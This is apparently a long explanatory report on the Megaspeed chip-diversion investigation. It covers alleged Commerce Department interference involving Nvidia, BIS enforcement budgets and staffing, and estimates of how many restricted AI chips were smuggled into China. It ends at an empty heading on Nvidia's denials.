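In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents working on the case. According to the Times report that Stanciuc relayed, he wrote that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. He told them in reply to keep handling the case strictly by the book, a Commerce official told the newspaper.

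A supplier's lawyer has ordinary reasons to call investigators who have asked for the supplier's records. Telling them that their boss gave permission is more awkward, because they might then worry about the consequences of saying no. *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that a Commerce official has since said Kessler "had not explicitly authorized" the contact beforehand. That wording leaves open whether Kessler said something that Teter could have taken as permission.

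Teter testified to two House committees on 2 December 2026 that he had contacted BIS after learning that Singaporean authorities had questioned Alice Huang. He said he wanted to find out what was happening and whether Nvidia could provide information. He also said he didn't believe he had encouraged Commerce to list Megaspeed or discouraged it from doing so. Nvidia says it routinely talks to BIS and other agencies.

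The Warren and Coons letter cites a Bloomberg report that Teter called Kessler about Singapore's reported detention of a Megaspeed executive. According to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), investigators were told after a call to get Kessler's approval for their contacts with Nvidia, and Commerce hasn't said who gave the order. Such an order could have protected the agents from lobbying, but it could also have slowed their access to an important source of evidence.

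### The move to the Justice Department

According to the Times's unnamed sources, as relayed by Stanciuc, some officials thought Nvidia had broken procedure by contacting the agents and might have compromised the case. Commerce then paused its work at the Justice Department's request, and Justice took over later in 2025. The joint statement says only that Justice "took the lead role" after the June inspection.

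Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and later complained that it had received little. The request came around when the case was being transferred, which may partly explain the response, but neither department has said so publicly. BIS has a practical reason to settle the complaint, since its agents relied on local officials for the June visit.

Cotton wrote his letter on 13 October 2025, four days after the Times published its investigation of Megaspeed. He asked Commerce to investigate the company, including its ownership and any ties to American chip companies. He identified its chief executive as James Tan, a Singaporean living in Shanghai. Megaspeed says Alice Huang left on 30 August.

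Little about the case became public over the following year, but some senior officials reportedly knew about the intelligence concerns well before the public did. Public Trust Tracker lists reports, all based on unnamed sources, that officials briefed President Trump in October 2025 about Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected spy, and that a classified memo on the subject circulated before Trump's May 2026 trip to China. Trump says he didn't hear about it at the time of the trip. If the reports are right, some of the officials discussing Megaspeed may have had intelligence to consider as well as sales records.

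### November 2026

On 9 November the Times reported that Commerce had stopped its inquiry after Nvidia intervened. Four days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, Defense and State departments and the Office of the US Trade Representative had favoured putting Megaspeed on the Entity List "for months, but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). He told viewers to ask Commerce about its "internal processes".

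Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. She said his department had resisted warnings from Treasury, State and Defense over many months and had suspended its investigation after Nvidia's lawyer contacted it. In the summary published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), she added that the suspension had let Megaspeed keep acquiring advanced chips. That claim is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's "no sell" decision, unless Megaspeed found other suppliers.

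Megaspeed told the Associated Press on 15 November that Alice Huang no longer had any role there and that it had hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. The company again denied breaking any law, according to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). The Commerce and Justice departments issued their joint statement the next day.

### The Entity List rule

BIS filed the rule adding Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November, and the Federal Register was due to publish it two days later. According to Bot Mutiny, BIS said it listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. Sellers now need a licence to supply Megaspeed with anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume that it should refuse applications.

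The rule covers seven companies, including Megaspeed's main company in Singapore, a Megaspeed company in Thailand, and Speedmatrix in Malaysia. It lists "7Road International" as another name for both the Singapore and Thai companies, which suggests that BIS doubts that Megaspeed fully separated from its former parent. But the rule doesn't name their owners.

Another of the seven is Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore. Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* identifies it as a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to protect its rights.

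BIS relied only on the risk of diversion, although its agents had visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The agents may not have found enough evidence that diversion had actually occurred, or BIS may have avoided saying anything that could complicate a prosecution.

Malaysia and Singapore responded quickly to the listing. Malaysia's trade ministry said a government agency would advise data centres not to host, rent space to or serve the seven companies, according to *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026). If operators follow this advice, it could hurt Megaspeed more than the listing does, because it affects chips the company already owns. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country's investigations were continuing and that it didn't want companies to use it "as a conduit" around American controls.

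### The hearings in Congress

House members questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. In May 2025, the month BIS asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records, he had said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. He told the senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

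Huang was more specific about Megaspeed in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026). He said that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" and that Nvidia would continue to investigate, but he didn't explain why Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. Nvidia could have done so as a precaution, without deciding that Megaspeed was guilty, but then it should be able to say what worried it.

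Huang also denied giving Alice Huang confidential information. He said the government had never given him a defensive briefing, in which officials warn someone that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting them. A warning might have made Nvidia check Megaspeed's orders more carefully, but it might also have exposed an intelligence investigation.

The committee's chairman, Republican Tim Scott, promised to find out "who knew what and when they knew it" and said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records. Warren accused Huang of repeatedly lying about Nvidia's sales to China. Both opening statements appear in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

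The House published the transcript of Teter's testimony on 7 December. The Republican chairmen of two House committees, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, said it raised "real questions" about whether Nvidia had basic systems for complying with export controls. Mast also has questions for Kessler. Lutnick's hearing before the Senate Banking Committee is scheduled for 17 December.

### What is documented and what is disputed

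The table separates what official documents and testimony establish from what critics and unnamed sources allege.

| Issue | Documented | Alleged | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Megaspeed divert chips? | BIS investigated it and listed it as a diversion risk | It shipped at least $7.5 billion of chips to China | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| Did Kessler let Nvidia contact the agents? | Teter contacted BIS | Teter told the agents that Kessler had given permission | A Commerce official says Kessler gave no explicit permission beforehand |
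| Did Nvidia's contact stop the inquiry? | Justice took the lead in the criminal investigation | Commerce paused its work at Justice's request after the contact | Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book" |
| Did Commerce delay the listing? | BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after inspecting it | Commerce resisted other departments for months | Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it", but still supports him |
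| Did Singapore get enough help? | American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed together | Singapore received "limited information or assistance" | The joint statement doesn't address the complaint |

In the new Super Micro indictment, prosecutors name Megaspeed as one of the customers for diverted servers. This is the closest they have come to publicly accusing the company, but Megaspeed isn't a defendant, and no court has tested the allegation at trial.

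### Was the transfer to prosecutors ordinary?

It is normal for the Justice Department to lead a criminal export case, because BIS can't bring criminal charges itself. If the June inspection produced evidence of a wilful violation, BIS would eventually have had to involve prosecutors.

The reported pause is more unusual, because BIS agents usually keep working on a case after prosecutors join it, as they did in the Super Micro investigation. Prosecutors might still ask them to pause, for example to avoid confusing a witness with two sets of interviews, but according to the Times's sources, this request followed concern that Nvidia's contact could taint the case.

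The case went to the Justice Department, which can seek prison sentences, and a worried supplier is unlikely to have wanted that. So even on that account, it is misleading to say simply that Nvidia got the investigation stopped. The department may have been protecting the investigation from interference, or from a defence lawyer's later claim that there had been some. The delay could still have harmed the investigation if witnesses left or chips were moved in the meantime.

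To settle the matter, it would help to know the date of the transfer, the reason Justice gave for it, and whether BIS agents still work on the case. Democratic House members Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked Lutnick about the date and the reason in their 19 November letter. They also asked whether Nvidia had received any non-public information about the evidence or the targets.

### Why did the listing take so long?

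The transfer can't fully explain the delay in listing Megaspeed. Prosecutors took over the criminal investigation, but Commerce kept its power to restrict sales. BIS eventually used that power while the criminal investigation was still open, so an open case didn't rule out a listing. Prosecutors may have asked BIS to wait while they gathered certain evidence, but neither department has said so.

Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Newsweek that BIS should have listed Megaspeed when the investigation began. But BIS needed specific facts to justify a listing, and publishing one as early as 2024 would have revealed to Megaspeed that it was under suspicion. After the June 2025 interview, a listing would no longer have revealed this to the company's chief executive.

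The Entity List applies to Nvidia, AMD and any independent reseller with Nvidia servers in stock, while Nvidia's "no sell" list is a private decision that binds only Nvidia, which can reverse it. These differences weaken the argument Commerce could make that the listing wasn't urgent once Nvidia had stopped selling.

The general pause in new listings explains only part of the delay. The pause began after 9 October 2025, and Lutnick reportedly argued that tougher export restrictions would inflame the trade war with China. But BIS had already inspected Megaspeed when it added 61 entries to the list in September and October 2025, and Megaspeed wasn't among them.

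The remaining explanation, which Bessent and Cantwell favour, is that Commerce's leaders didn't want to act. The timing gives this some support. BIS listed Megaspeed two weeks after the Times story and, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, who had resigned 11 days earlier. BIS cited a risk of diversion, but its rule mentions no new discovery that would explain why it acted in November rather than a year before.

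But Bessent didn't say that the departments had voted. The trade representative has no seat on the committee that decides listings, and State and Defense alone would not be a majority. With Treasury, they would have had three of the five votes, enough to list Megaspeed over Commerce's objection. The committee's records should show whether and when they voted. If they voted months before 23 November, BIS held back a decision they had already made. If they voted only that month, Lutnick will have to explain why the proposal took so long to reach a vote.

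## Does Commerce have the staff, money and independence to enforce the rules?

BIS's enforcement unit is small for the job it does, and Congress has given the bureau much less new money than it requested. But some current and former officials allege that a bigger problem than money in 2025 was that Commerce's leaders obstructed dozens of investigations involving Nvidia chips. A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calls any claim that he interfered "completely false".

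### How much money BIS has

| Fiscal year | BIS budget | BIS posts | Enforcement budget | Enforcement posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | $191 million | 585 | $86 million | 247 |
| 2025, enacted | $191 million | – | About $87 million | – |
| 2026, requested | $303 million | 830 | $192 million | 473 |
| 2026, enacted | $235 million | – | – | 299 (July 2026) |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | 1,077 | – | – |

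For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration requested an extra $112 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the largest increase in the bureau's history. Of that, $106 million was for enforcement, according to the bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*. The money would have paid for 226 new enforcement posts, including enough to more than double the number of export control officers abroad.

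The House Appropriations Committee's bill included the full amount (Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025)), but the Senate committee approved only $211 million (Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025)). They settled on $235 million, and President Trump signed the increase into law on 23 January 2026, according to McPherson (2026). BIS got 23 percent more than the year before, about two-fifths of the increase it had asked for.

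It isn't clear how many people the new money will pay for. An April 2026 Bloomberg article, republished by TTNews as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, reported that most of it was for "hundreds" of enforcement jobs. That is probably too high, because BIS had priced its 226 enforcement posts at about $469,000 each, and at that price the whole $44 million increase would pay for only 94. The article also reported that BIS aimed to add 100 staff by July, which fits the budget better.

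BIS claims to have greatly increased its enforcement staff. In July 2026 it had 299 posts, 52 more than in fiscal 2024, and it had roughly doubled its staff abroad. But some of the posts may be vacant.

For fiscal 2027, the administration has requested a much larger increase of 91.5 percent in BIS's funding, almost all of it for enforcement, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides*.

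### How thinly the agents are spread

In its 2026 budget request, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that each agent was handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, far more than agents at comparable agencies. An agent who works 230 days a year and ignores all the leads could spend about nine days on each case.

BIS was asking for money, so it had a reason to emphasise the burden. Cases also vary greatly in size. An agent might need only days to finish one about a gun part in a suitcase, but would have to neglect many others to work on one as large as the Super Micro case.

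### Has BIS lost a fifth of its staff?

In a July 2026 letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff and that the loss had contributed to major delays at BIS. She cited the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026) reports that 9,521 people left Commerce in 2025, or 21 percent of its average workforce. The department also hired people, so its workforce shrank by only about 14 percent, from 48,804 to 42,084. These figures cover the whole department, including the weather service and the Census Bureau. BIS accounts for little more than 1 percent of the department, and GAO gave no separate figure for it.

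BIS did shrink by almost as much as Warren's figure suggests. Its headcount fell by 101 people, or 19 percent, between 2024 and April 2026, according to federal personnel data cited by TTNews.

Many of the losses were outside the enforcement unit. Nearly a fifth of the 218 people in Export Administration, the licensing side of BIS, had left. About half of a roughly 85-person office that restricts risky foreign technology in the United States had also left, for a total of about 80 departures across the two. The article gives no figure for enforcement, and the counts cover slightly different periods, so they can't show how many agents left.

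BIS can therefore be short of staff overall while its enforcement unit grows. But the loss of licensing staff also affects enforcement, because agents need colleagues who understand the technology and can spot a suspicious application. At least 15 licensing officers have left, along with the director responsible for chip licences. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and didn't want to change how they worked.

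Warren asked BIS how many employees had left since January 2025 and how many it had replaced. The answer would show whether the new enforcement posts are a net increase in staff.

### What Senate investigators found in 2024

The shortage of money predates the Trump administration. In December 2024, the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations finished a 15-month inquiry into why American chips kept turning up in Russian weapons. They called export enforcement "inadequate at every level", although their own party controlled the Senate and the White House.

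They blamed Congress first, because BIS's funding had hardly changed since 2010 while its national security work had grown drastically. BIS couldn't afford enough inspections abroad, and its main computer systems dated from 2006.

The staff also found that BIS had made poor use of its legal powers. It let chip companies design their own compliance programmes without requiring particular safeguards or an outside review. It had not done enough to charge companies with "knowing" violations, which are more serious than honest mistakes. The staff also wrote that BIS had not imposed significant fines, though that is hard to reconcile with the $300 million it had fined Seagate the year before.

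Fines have changed the most since then. In February 2026, Applied Materials settled for $252 million, more than BIS's budget for the year. BIS also adopted part of another recommendation in November 2026, when it began requiring chip exporters to investigate their customers. Its computers have improved the least, as the 2026 audits of its inspections showed.

### The allegation that chip cases stalled

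CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (November 2026) reported that former officials described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick, and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling.

A second CBS report on 3 December, Boswell and Vincent's *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, described a much broader problem than Megaspeed. Dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025, according to an extract in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). Agents became so frustrated that they began taking cases to the FBI.

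The report relied on four people familiar with BIS's enforcement work, whom CBS didn't name. Edwards (2026), in *'This stinks to high heavens'*, relays their main claims:

- One source counted "50 or 60 investigations" involving Nvidia chips and other companies. The source said the cases were "macheted down" after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, including chief executive Jensen Huang and general counsel Tim Teter.
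- A Commerce official said investigations of some high-volume chip exporters "just went away".
- A former official said that investigators were "not empowered to pursue the enforcement of the law to its fullest extent".
- A former law enforcement official said the Super Micro case had begun at Commerce, and that investigators don't normally bring in a partner unless they are "really stopped up".
- One source said that Teter and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler spoke several times a day.

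Besides the spokesman's denial, Lutnick has said he has "nothing to hide", according to *Top Trump Goon Thrown Under the Bus by His Own Team* (Neal, 2026). Nvidia didn't respond to CBS.

Several people described stalled cases, but the number of them comes from one source, who may have counted early inquiries as well as full investigations. Some cases would have ended anyway, because agents often follow up suspicions that turn out to be wrong. The meetings with Nvidia could also have been innocent, since investigators needed the company's sales records.

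BIS and the FBI often work together, so taking a case to the FBI isn't suspicious in itself. But CBS's sources allege that agents went to the FBI to get around their own superiors, which would be unusual.

Bloomberg's reporting on licensing gives the allegations some support. According to the people it interviewed, Kessler insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every licence, and Lutnick often demanded the final word. A person familiar with the bureau's operations said the account of Lutnick's involvement was false. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Commerce's leaders took unusually close control of routine decisions and may have done the same with investigations. But this would also suggest that Nvidia's cases were slow because senior officials wanted to approve everything, not to protect Nvidia.

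### What the charges and fines can show

In November the Justice and Commerce departments defended their record by pointing to the 17 chip-smuggling defendants and the 18-fold rise in penalties. Kessler has also said administrative penalties had already doubled again in 2026, according to Torres Trade Law.

The 2025 charges in the ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor cases show that chip enforcement didn't stop completely that year. But those cases involved small companies, while at least some of the stalled cases reportedly concerned high-volume exporters.

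The totals would also look much the same if CBS's sources were right. If agents took the Super Micro case to the FBI because their superiors were blocking it, the resulting charges would still count towards the 17 defendants, and Commerce would get credit for a case it had obstructed.

The fines are even weaker evidence about the alleged obstruction, since none of the largest involved smuggled AI chips. At 26 cases per agent, 50 or 60 investigations are about the normal caseload of two agents, so BIS could have dropped them all and still reported a record year.

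Attorney General Todd Blanche said in early December that the Justice Department wasn't investigating Lutnick, according to EconoTimes' *Blanche Denies Justice Department Probe Into Lutnick Over Nvidia Export Controls* (2026). This doesn't settle whether Commerce can enforce the rules independently, because a cabinet secretary can slow an investigation without committing a crime.

### Can one department promote exports and police them?

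Commerce helps American companies sell abroad, takes part in trade negotiations and punishes illegal exports. These jobs can conflict. A large chip sale to Malaysia is a success for the officials who promote exports, but BIS agents may have to ask whether the buyer is a front.

The conflict also affects individual inspectors, because export control officers posted abroad belong to the Foreign Commercial Service, whose main job is to help American exporters find customers.

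BIS itself has conflicting duties. It also investigates whether imports threaten national security, and the president can use its findings to justify tariffs. In its 2026 budget request, BIS said it was doing far more of this work than ever before. The same leaders therefore oversee both chip export investigations and work on tariffs that affect many of the same countries.

The Affiliates Rule shows how trade talks can override enforcement. Soon after BIS introduced it, China announced broad restrictions on rare earth exports and cited the rule as part of its justification, according to TTNews. The US then suspended the rule as part of a trade truce. The suspension may have been worth it, since American manufacturers need rare earths, but it was not based on whether the rule helped stop diversion.

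The main argument for keeping enforcement at Commerce is that its staff have the information needed to do it. Licensing officers know which customers BIS has turned down, and BIS engineers can tell whether a "low-technology" part is really an AI chip. Agents in another department might get this information later or not at all. BIS can also threaten to withhold future licences, which may worry an exporter more than a fine. Someone also has to weigh security against trade, because a badly designed restriction can cost American companies sales without keeping chips from China.

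Other agencies combine some of these jobs successfully. The Treasury's sanctions office, for example, issues licences, maintains blacklists and imposes civil fines, but it doesn't also have to promote exports.

**The case for moving enforcement** is that agents shouldn't work for officials who need the cooperation of the companies under investigation. Bloomberg's sources said that when chip companies complained about delays, Kessler told them to call him to get a licence approved. An official who deals with exporters this way may find it awkward to approve an investigation of their customers, even if nobody asks for a favour.

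Congress has separated promotion from regulation before. In 1974 it abolished the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulatory work to a new commission, largely because the two roles conflicted.

The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, which have far more agents, could take over the criminal cases. But chip smuggling would compete with terrorism and drug trafficking for those agents' time, and someone would still have to handle BIS's civil cases. A new independent agency could handle both kinds of case, though it would take years to build.

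Neither change would fully protect investigations from politics. The attorney general and the commerce secretary both work for the president, and the White House can pressure either one if it wants to avoid angering China during trade talks. Moving the agents would do more to limit Nvidia's access to their superiors than to protect investigations from a president's trade policy.

### Too few resources, or too little will?

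If BIS simply lacks staff, Congress can fix the problem with money. If its leaders are holding cases back, more agents would just produce more stalled cases. The two explanations predict different things:

| Evidence | If BIS lacked staff or money | If leaders held cases back |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases stalled | Many kinds, including guns and aircraft parts | Mostly cases involving Nvidia or China |
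| Where they stopped | With overloaded agents | With senior officials who had to approve the next step |
| When they stopped | After staff left or caseloads rose | After company executives contacted senior officials |
| Steps that need little staff time | BIS took them | BIS didn't take them |

Some public evidence suggests that BIS lacks the resources to enforce the rules. Inspections are rare, caseloads are heavy, and its software is old. The administration has also asked for two very large budget increases in a row, which would be odd if it wanted weak enforcement in general. Congress is partly to blame because it granted so little of the first increase.

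Other evidence is harder to explain by a lack of staff. Staff losses could have slowed additions to the Entity List, but they are unlikely to have stopped them completely for more than nine months. Sending an "is informed" letter to a chip seller also takes much less work than a criminal investigation, yet BIS hasn't said that it sent one about Megaspeed.

BIS took an average of 62 days to process a license application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, even though it received fewer applications. It had lost licensing officers, which could explain the delays, but if Bloomberg's sources are right, finished applications may also have been waiting for Kessler. The person familiar with the bureau denied that tighter control had caused a backlog.

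The referrals to the FBI are also ambiguous. An agent with 26 cases might ask the FBI for help because the FBI has more people, or because a superior won't approve a subpoena. The former official's phrase "not empowered" suggests the second reason, but it is one person's description.

Both explanations can also be true. The administration may want strong enforcement against Russia and gun smugglers but not against Chinese chip buyers during a trade truce. A senior official in an overloaded office could let a sensitive case lapse without anyone noticing, because so many others are late.

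BIS's files could settle much of this. For each of the 50 or 60 alleged cases, the files should show when agents opened it, what they last asked permission to do, who answered and why the case closed. A congressional committee could request the files under ECRA and compare the dates in them with those of Kessler's calls and meetings with Nvidia. It could also compare the progress of these cases with that of cases unrelated to chips.

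## How many chips are diverted despite the restrictions?

Nobody knows how many restricted chips smugglers have taken into China. The most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the 660,000 figure is right, smuggled chips provided about a third of the computing power in China.

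### Why nobody has a count

BIS's records mostly end with a chip's first shipment abroad, and smugglers don't report later shipments. Chinese authorities have little reason to investigate either, because selling the chips isn't illegal in China. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found middlemen there who connect buyers with suppliers, and shops that repair banned chips.

The estimates also leave out some violations. They cover chips that physically reached China, so they exclude chips that a Chinese company's subsidiary bought unlawfully and kept in Malaysia.

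Because chips differ in computing power, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. An A100, an older chip, counts as about 0.3, an H200 as 1 and a newer B200 as 2.5. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, counts as 0.15. This understates its value, because the unit doesn't measure memory, and the H20 has enough memory bandwidth to run trained AI models very well.

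### The first estimates

Gregory Allen testified to the House science committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia chip smuggling before October 2023. Until then, Chinese companies could lawfully buy slightly weakened versions of Nvidia's best chips. Industry sources told Allen that large operations were running by early 2024.

In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers had taken about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They modelled smuggling through shell companies that buy small quantities from resellers and through real cloud companies that buy in bulk and send some of the chips on. They took plausible numbers of companies and order sizes from press reports, then ran a simulation many times with different values. Epoch AI converts their result to about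 103,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that a third of the chips were A100s.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Several brokers may advertise the same servers, and the listings leave out everything already sold.

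A month later, the Financial Times article *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* reported that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion of restricted chips in three months. The newspaper relied on sales contracts and people who knew about the deals. Epoch AI converts the sum to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, assuming just over half the chips were B200s. Multiplying this three-month figure by four would probably overstate the annual total, because the United States had just restricted the H20 and Chinese buyers were looking for replacements.

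### Adding up the known cases

Epoch AI listed 12 alleged smuggling cases from indictments and press investigations. Together they involve about 282,000 H100-equivalents, but two of them account for nearly 90 percent of that:

- Super Micro: 141,000. This counts all $2.5 billion of servers that the alleged front company bought, although prosecutors say only that "most" of them went to China.
- Megaspeed: 111,000. This counts about 50,000 chips that Nvidia couldn't find when it audited the company in late 2025.

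Nvidia has since disputed the Megaspeed figure. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, of which the audit found 86,000, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but didn't say how many it had found in those warehouses. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips. The Megaspeed and Super Micro cases may overlap, since prosecutors now allege that the Super Micro conspirators diverted servers for Megaspeed.

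Epoch AI allows for these doubts and then for smuggling that nobody has noticed. A simplified version of its calculation shows which assumption matters most. Count three quarters of the Super Micro servers, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all of the other cases, which gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Then take off 20 percent for false or exaggerated reports, which leaves 153,000. Finally, divide by the share of smuggling that has come to light:

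| Share that has come to light | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.5 million |
| 25 percent | 610,000 |
| 80 percent | 190,000 |

The full model gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Nobody has measured that rate for chips, and Epoch AI bases its central guess of about 25 percent on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If Nvidia did find all of Megaspeed's chips, the middle figure in the table would fall to about 440,000.

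### Counting sellers and comparing prices

Epoch AI made a second estimate from the Chinese resale market by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, and Epoch assumed that most sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

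Epoch AI's headline figure of 660,000 is the average of the two estimates. The average has a narrower range than either estimate, which is justified only if their errors are unrelated. But both methods rely on press reports, and five cases appear in both sets of evidence.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, estimates that 452,000 chips were diverted in 2024 and 2025, with a range of 193,500 to 1.3 million. It adds Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024 to a new simulation for 2025. The simulation's median was 240,000 until prosecutors announced the Super Micro case, which raised it to 312,000. Epoch AI also used some of Grunewald and Fist's assumptions, so the similarity of the three estimates is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it would be if they were independent.

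Prices give a rough idea of scarcity. In one deal on Epoch AI's list, servers originally priced at $180 million sold for $230 million, a 28 percent markup. In another, servers originally priced at $50 million sold for $103 million, more than double. A falling markup could mean that more smuggled chips are arriving, but it could also mean that buyers have found lawful alternatives.

### Comparing trade records with power supplies

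Smugglers have much less reason to deceive Chinese customs than Malaysian customs, so comparing the two countries' records can reveal exports missing from Malaysia's records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The $3.2 billion gap would amount to 140,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices implied by the Super Micro case and the Financial Times report, roughly $18,000 to $23,000 each. That assumes every missing server contained advanced AI chips. The gap may also have causes other than diversion. For example, China may record a Malaysian-made server as an import from Malaysia even if it arrived through another country.

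C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data for individual shipments and found far less (C4ADS 2026). It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips that were named in the records, so it missed any chips shipped under a false label.

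Shipments into Southeast Asia are harder to interpret. Taiwan exported $1.9 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Some of these systems may have been bound for China, but Malaysia was also building data centres, and buyers were hurrying to order before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect.

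Electricity requirements can help show whether such purchases are plausible. Grunewald calculates that the servers a Bangkok company reportedly received in the Super Micro case would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. All of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts. This comparison makes the order very suspicious, though it can't show where the servers went.

The largest single allegation, in The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang*, is that $7.5 billion of shipments went through a network linked to the former Megaspeed executive. Grunewald puts the number of banned chips that reached China at about 240,000. But EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) notes that the network supplied either chips or remote access to them, and that the reporting didn't establish how many chips physically entered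 China.

| Estimate | Published | Period | Published figure | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 103,000 |
| Financial Times | July 2025 | Three months of 2025 | More than $1 billion | About 44,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Spring 2026 | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI, cases and sellers | April 2026 | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 660,000 |
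| Epoch AI, Malaysian trade | September 2026 | 2024–25 | More than $3 billion | 140,000–180,000 |
| C4ADS | September 2026 | 2023–25 | $13.4 million | Under 1,000 |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. None of them covers 2026.

### How much do smuggled chips matter to China?

ChinaTalk compared smuggled chips with China's other sources of computing power:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Share of total |
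|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |

By this count, smugglers brought in about as much computing power as China legally imported. Smuggled chips provide 25 percent of the computing power physically in China, or 33 percent using Epoch AI's higher estimate. The share would be 18 percent at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 54 percent at the high end.

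The figure for Chinese-made chips includes Huawei processors, some of which contain TSMC-made silicon that a front company allegedly diverted. Some of the computing power counted as domestic therefore also depended on breaking US rules.

Chinese companies probably got more computing power from renting than from smuggling, and most of the renting was generally considered lawful before November 2026. Even if BIS had stopped every smuggler, these companies would still have had most of their computing power.

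Licensed sales may eventually reduce the demand for smuggled chips, but they had done little by November 2026. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since the United States decided in December 2025 to allow the sales.

### Nvidia's denials

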